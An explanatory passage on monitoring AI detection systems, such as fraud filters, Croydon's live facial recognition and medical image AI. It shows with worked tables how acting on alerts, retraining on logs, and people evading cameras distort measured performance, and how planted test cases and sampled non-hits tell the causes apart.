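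More use of AI also produces more incidents, even if each use is as safe as before. Abraham and colleagues divided the self-driving incidents by the miles driven in California and found a falling rate, though the fall could be due to chance. They had no count of uses for deepfakes, so they used the popularity of deepfake software on the code-sharing site GitHub, along with Google searches as a measure of attention. These are rough substitutes, since someone can bookmark a program without using it. The raw count is more useful as a lower bound, which *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) considers reasonable for most kinds of harm because so many incidents go unreported.

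### When hits change what comes next

Operators act on hits, which changes the cases that reach the system later. Suppose a chatbot company has 1,000 fraudulent accounts and bans every account its filter flags. Half of the accounts belong to careless fraudsters, and the filter flags 80% of these in a month. The other half belong to careful fraudsters, and the filter flags 20% of these. No new fraudsters join.

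| Month | Careless accounts | Careful accounts | Hits | Misses | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| 2 | 100 | 400 | 160 | 340 | 32% |
| 3 | 20 | 320 | 80 | 260 | 24% |

The hits fall by 84% but the misses fall by only about half, so the hits alone make the problem look nearly solved. The filter's sensitivity halves although nobody has changed the filter. If some of the careless fraudsters learned to be careful instead of leaving, the hits would still fall, and there would be more misses.

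In Croydon, the alert rate at North End was 0.61 per 1,000 faces from January to March and 0.72 from April to October, a rise that could be chance. Arrests might have been expected to lower the rate by leaving fewer wanted people in the area. Three quarters of the people arrested in the first three months of the lamppost trial lived locally, according to the Metropolitan Police's *100 arrests following new Live Facial Recognition pilot in Croydon*. The force adds new names to its lists, which may make up for the arrests. It also reports that crime in the area fell by 10.5% during the trial. These alert rates and the fall in crime could both have occurred even if some wanted people had moved to streets without cameras.

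Acting on a hit can also change the evidence about whether it was right. If software warns that a patient is about to become seriously ill and doctors prevent the illness, the warning looks like a false alert. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of how organisations run AI systems, presents this as a particular problem in medicine. It describes a monitoring system for medical images that uses a language model to extract diagnoses from radiologists' reports and compares them with the AI's output. Such reports can cover scans that the AI passed as clear, so they can reveal misses, but the extracted diagnoses may contain errors.

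Retraining a word-list filter on its log can make matters worse. The new training data will include abusive messages with listed words as examples of abuse. Abusive messages with code words will either be missing or, if the company treats everything unflagged as harmless, be labeled acceptable. In the second case, the new version learns to let code words through, and it will score close to 100% when the company tests it on its own records.

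### Telling the explanations apart

To find out why hits have fallen from 100 to 70, an operator needs measurements repeated the same way each time. It can test the system on the same planted cases every month, check a random sample of non-hits at a fixed rate, and, when the software changes, run the old version beside the new one for a while on the same cases. The next table gives the results to expect from four causes, assuming the system used to catch 80% of real cases and a check of 20,000 non-hits used to find about five misses.

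| Cause of the fall | Planted cases caught | Misses among 20,000 non-hits | Hits by the old version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer wanted people walk past | 80% | 3 or 4 | 70 |
| The new software is worse | 56% | 11 | 100 |
| A camera fault affects both versions | 56% | 11 | 70 |
| Wanted people learn to avoid the camera's view | 80% | 11 | 70 |

No single column distinguishes all four. Planted cases are the cheapest, since about 55 volunteers walking past once in each round would usually reveal a fall from 80% to 56%. Using the same volunteers and photos each time keeps differences between faces from affecting the comparison. But volunteers would keep looking at the camera after wanted people had stopped, so their results wouldn't change in the last case.

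Checking non-hits covers that case but takes far more work. If the reviewers treated seven or more misses as a sign that sensitivity had fallen, they would be right more than nine times in ten. They need to look equally hard each month, because a more careful reviewer finds more misses. They also can't recognise someone whose face is completely hidden, so an operator could mistake good disguises for a fall in prevalence.

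When only a few checks are possible, it may be better to run them when something seems to have changed. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) describes a method that tracks gradual changes without labels, estimates its own uncertainty, and helps decide when to obtain a few labels. An operator that did this would still need some checks at a fixed rate, because changes that don't affect the inputs would never trigger the extra ones.
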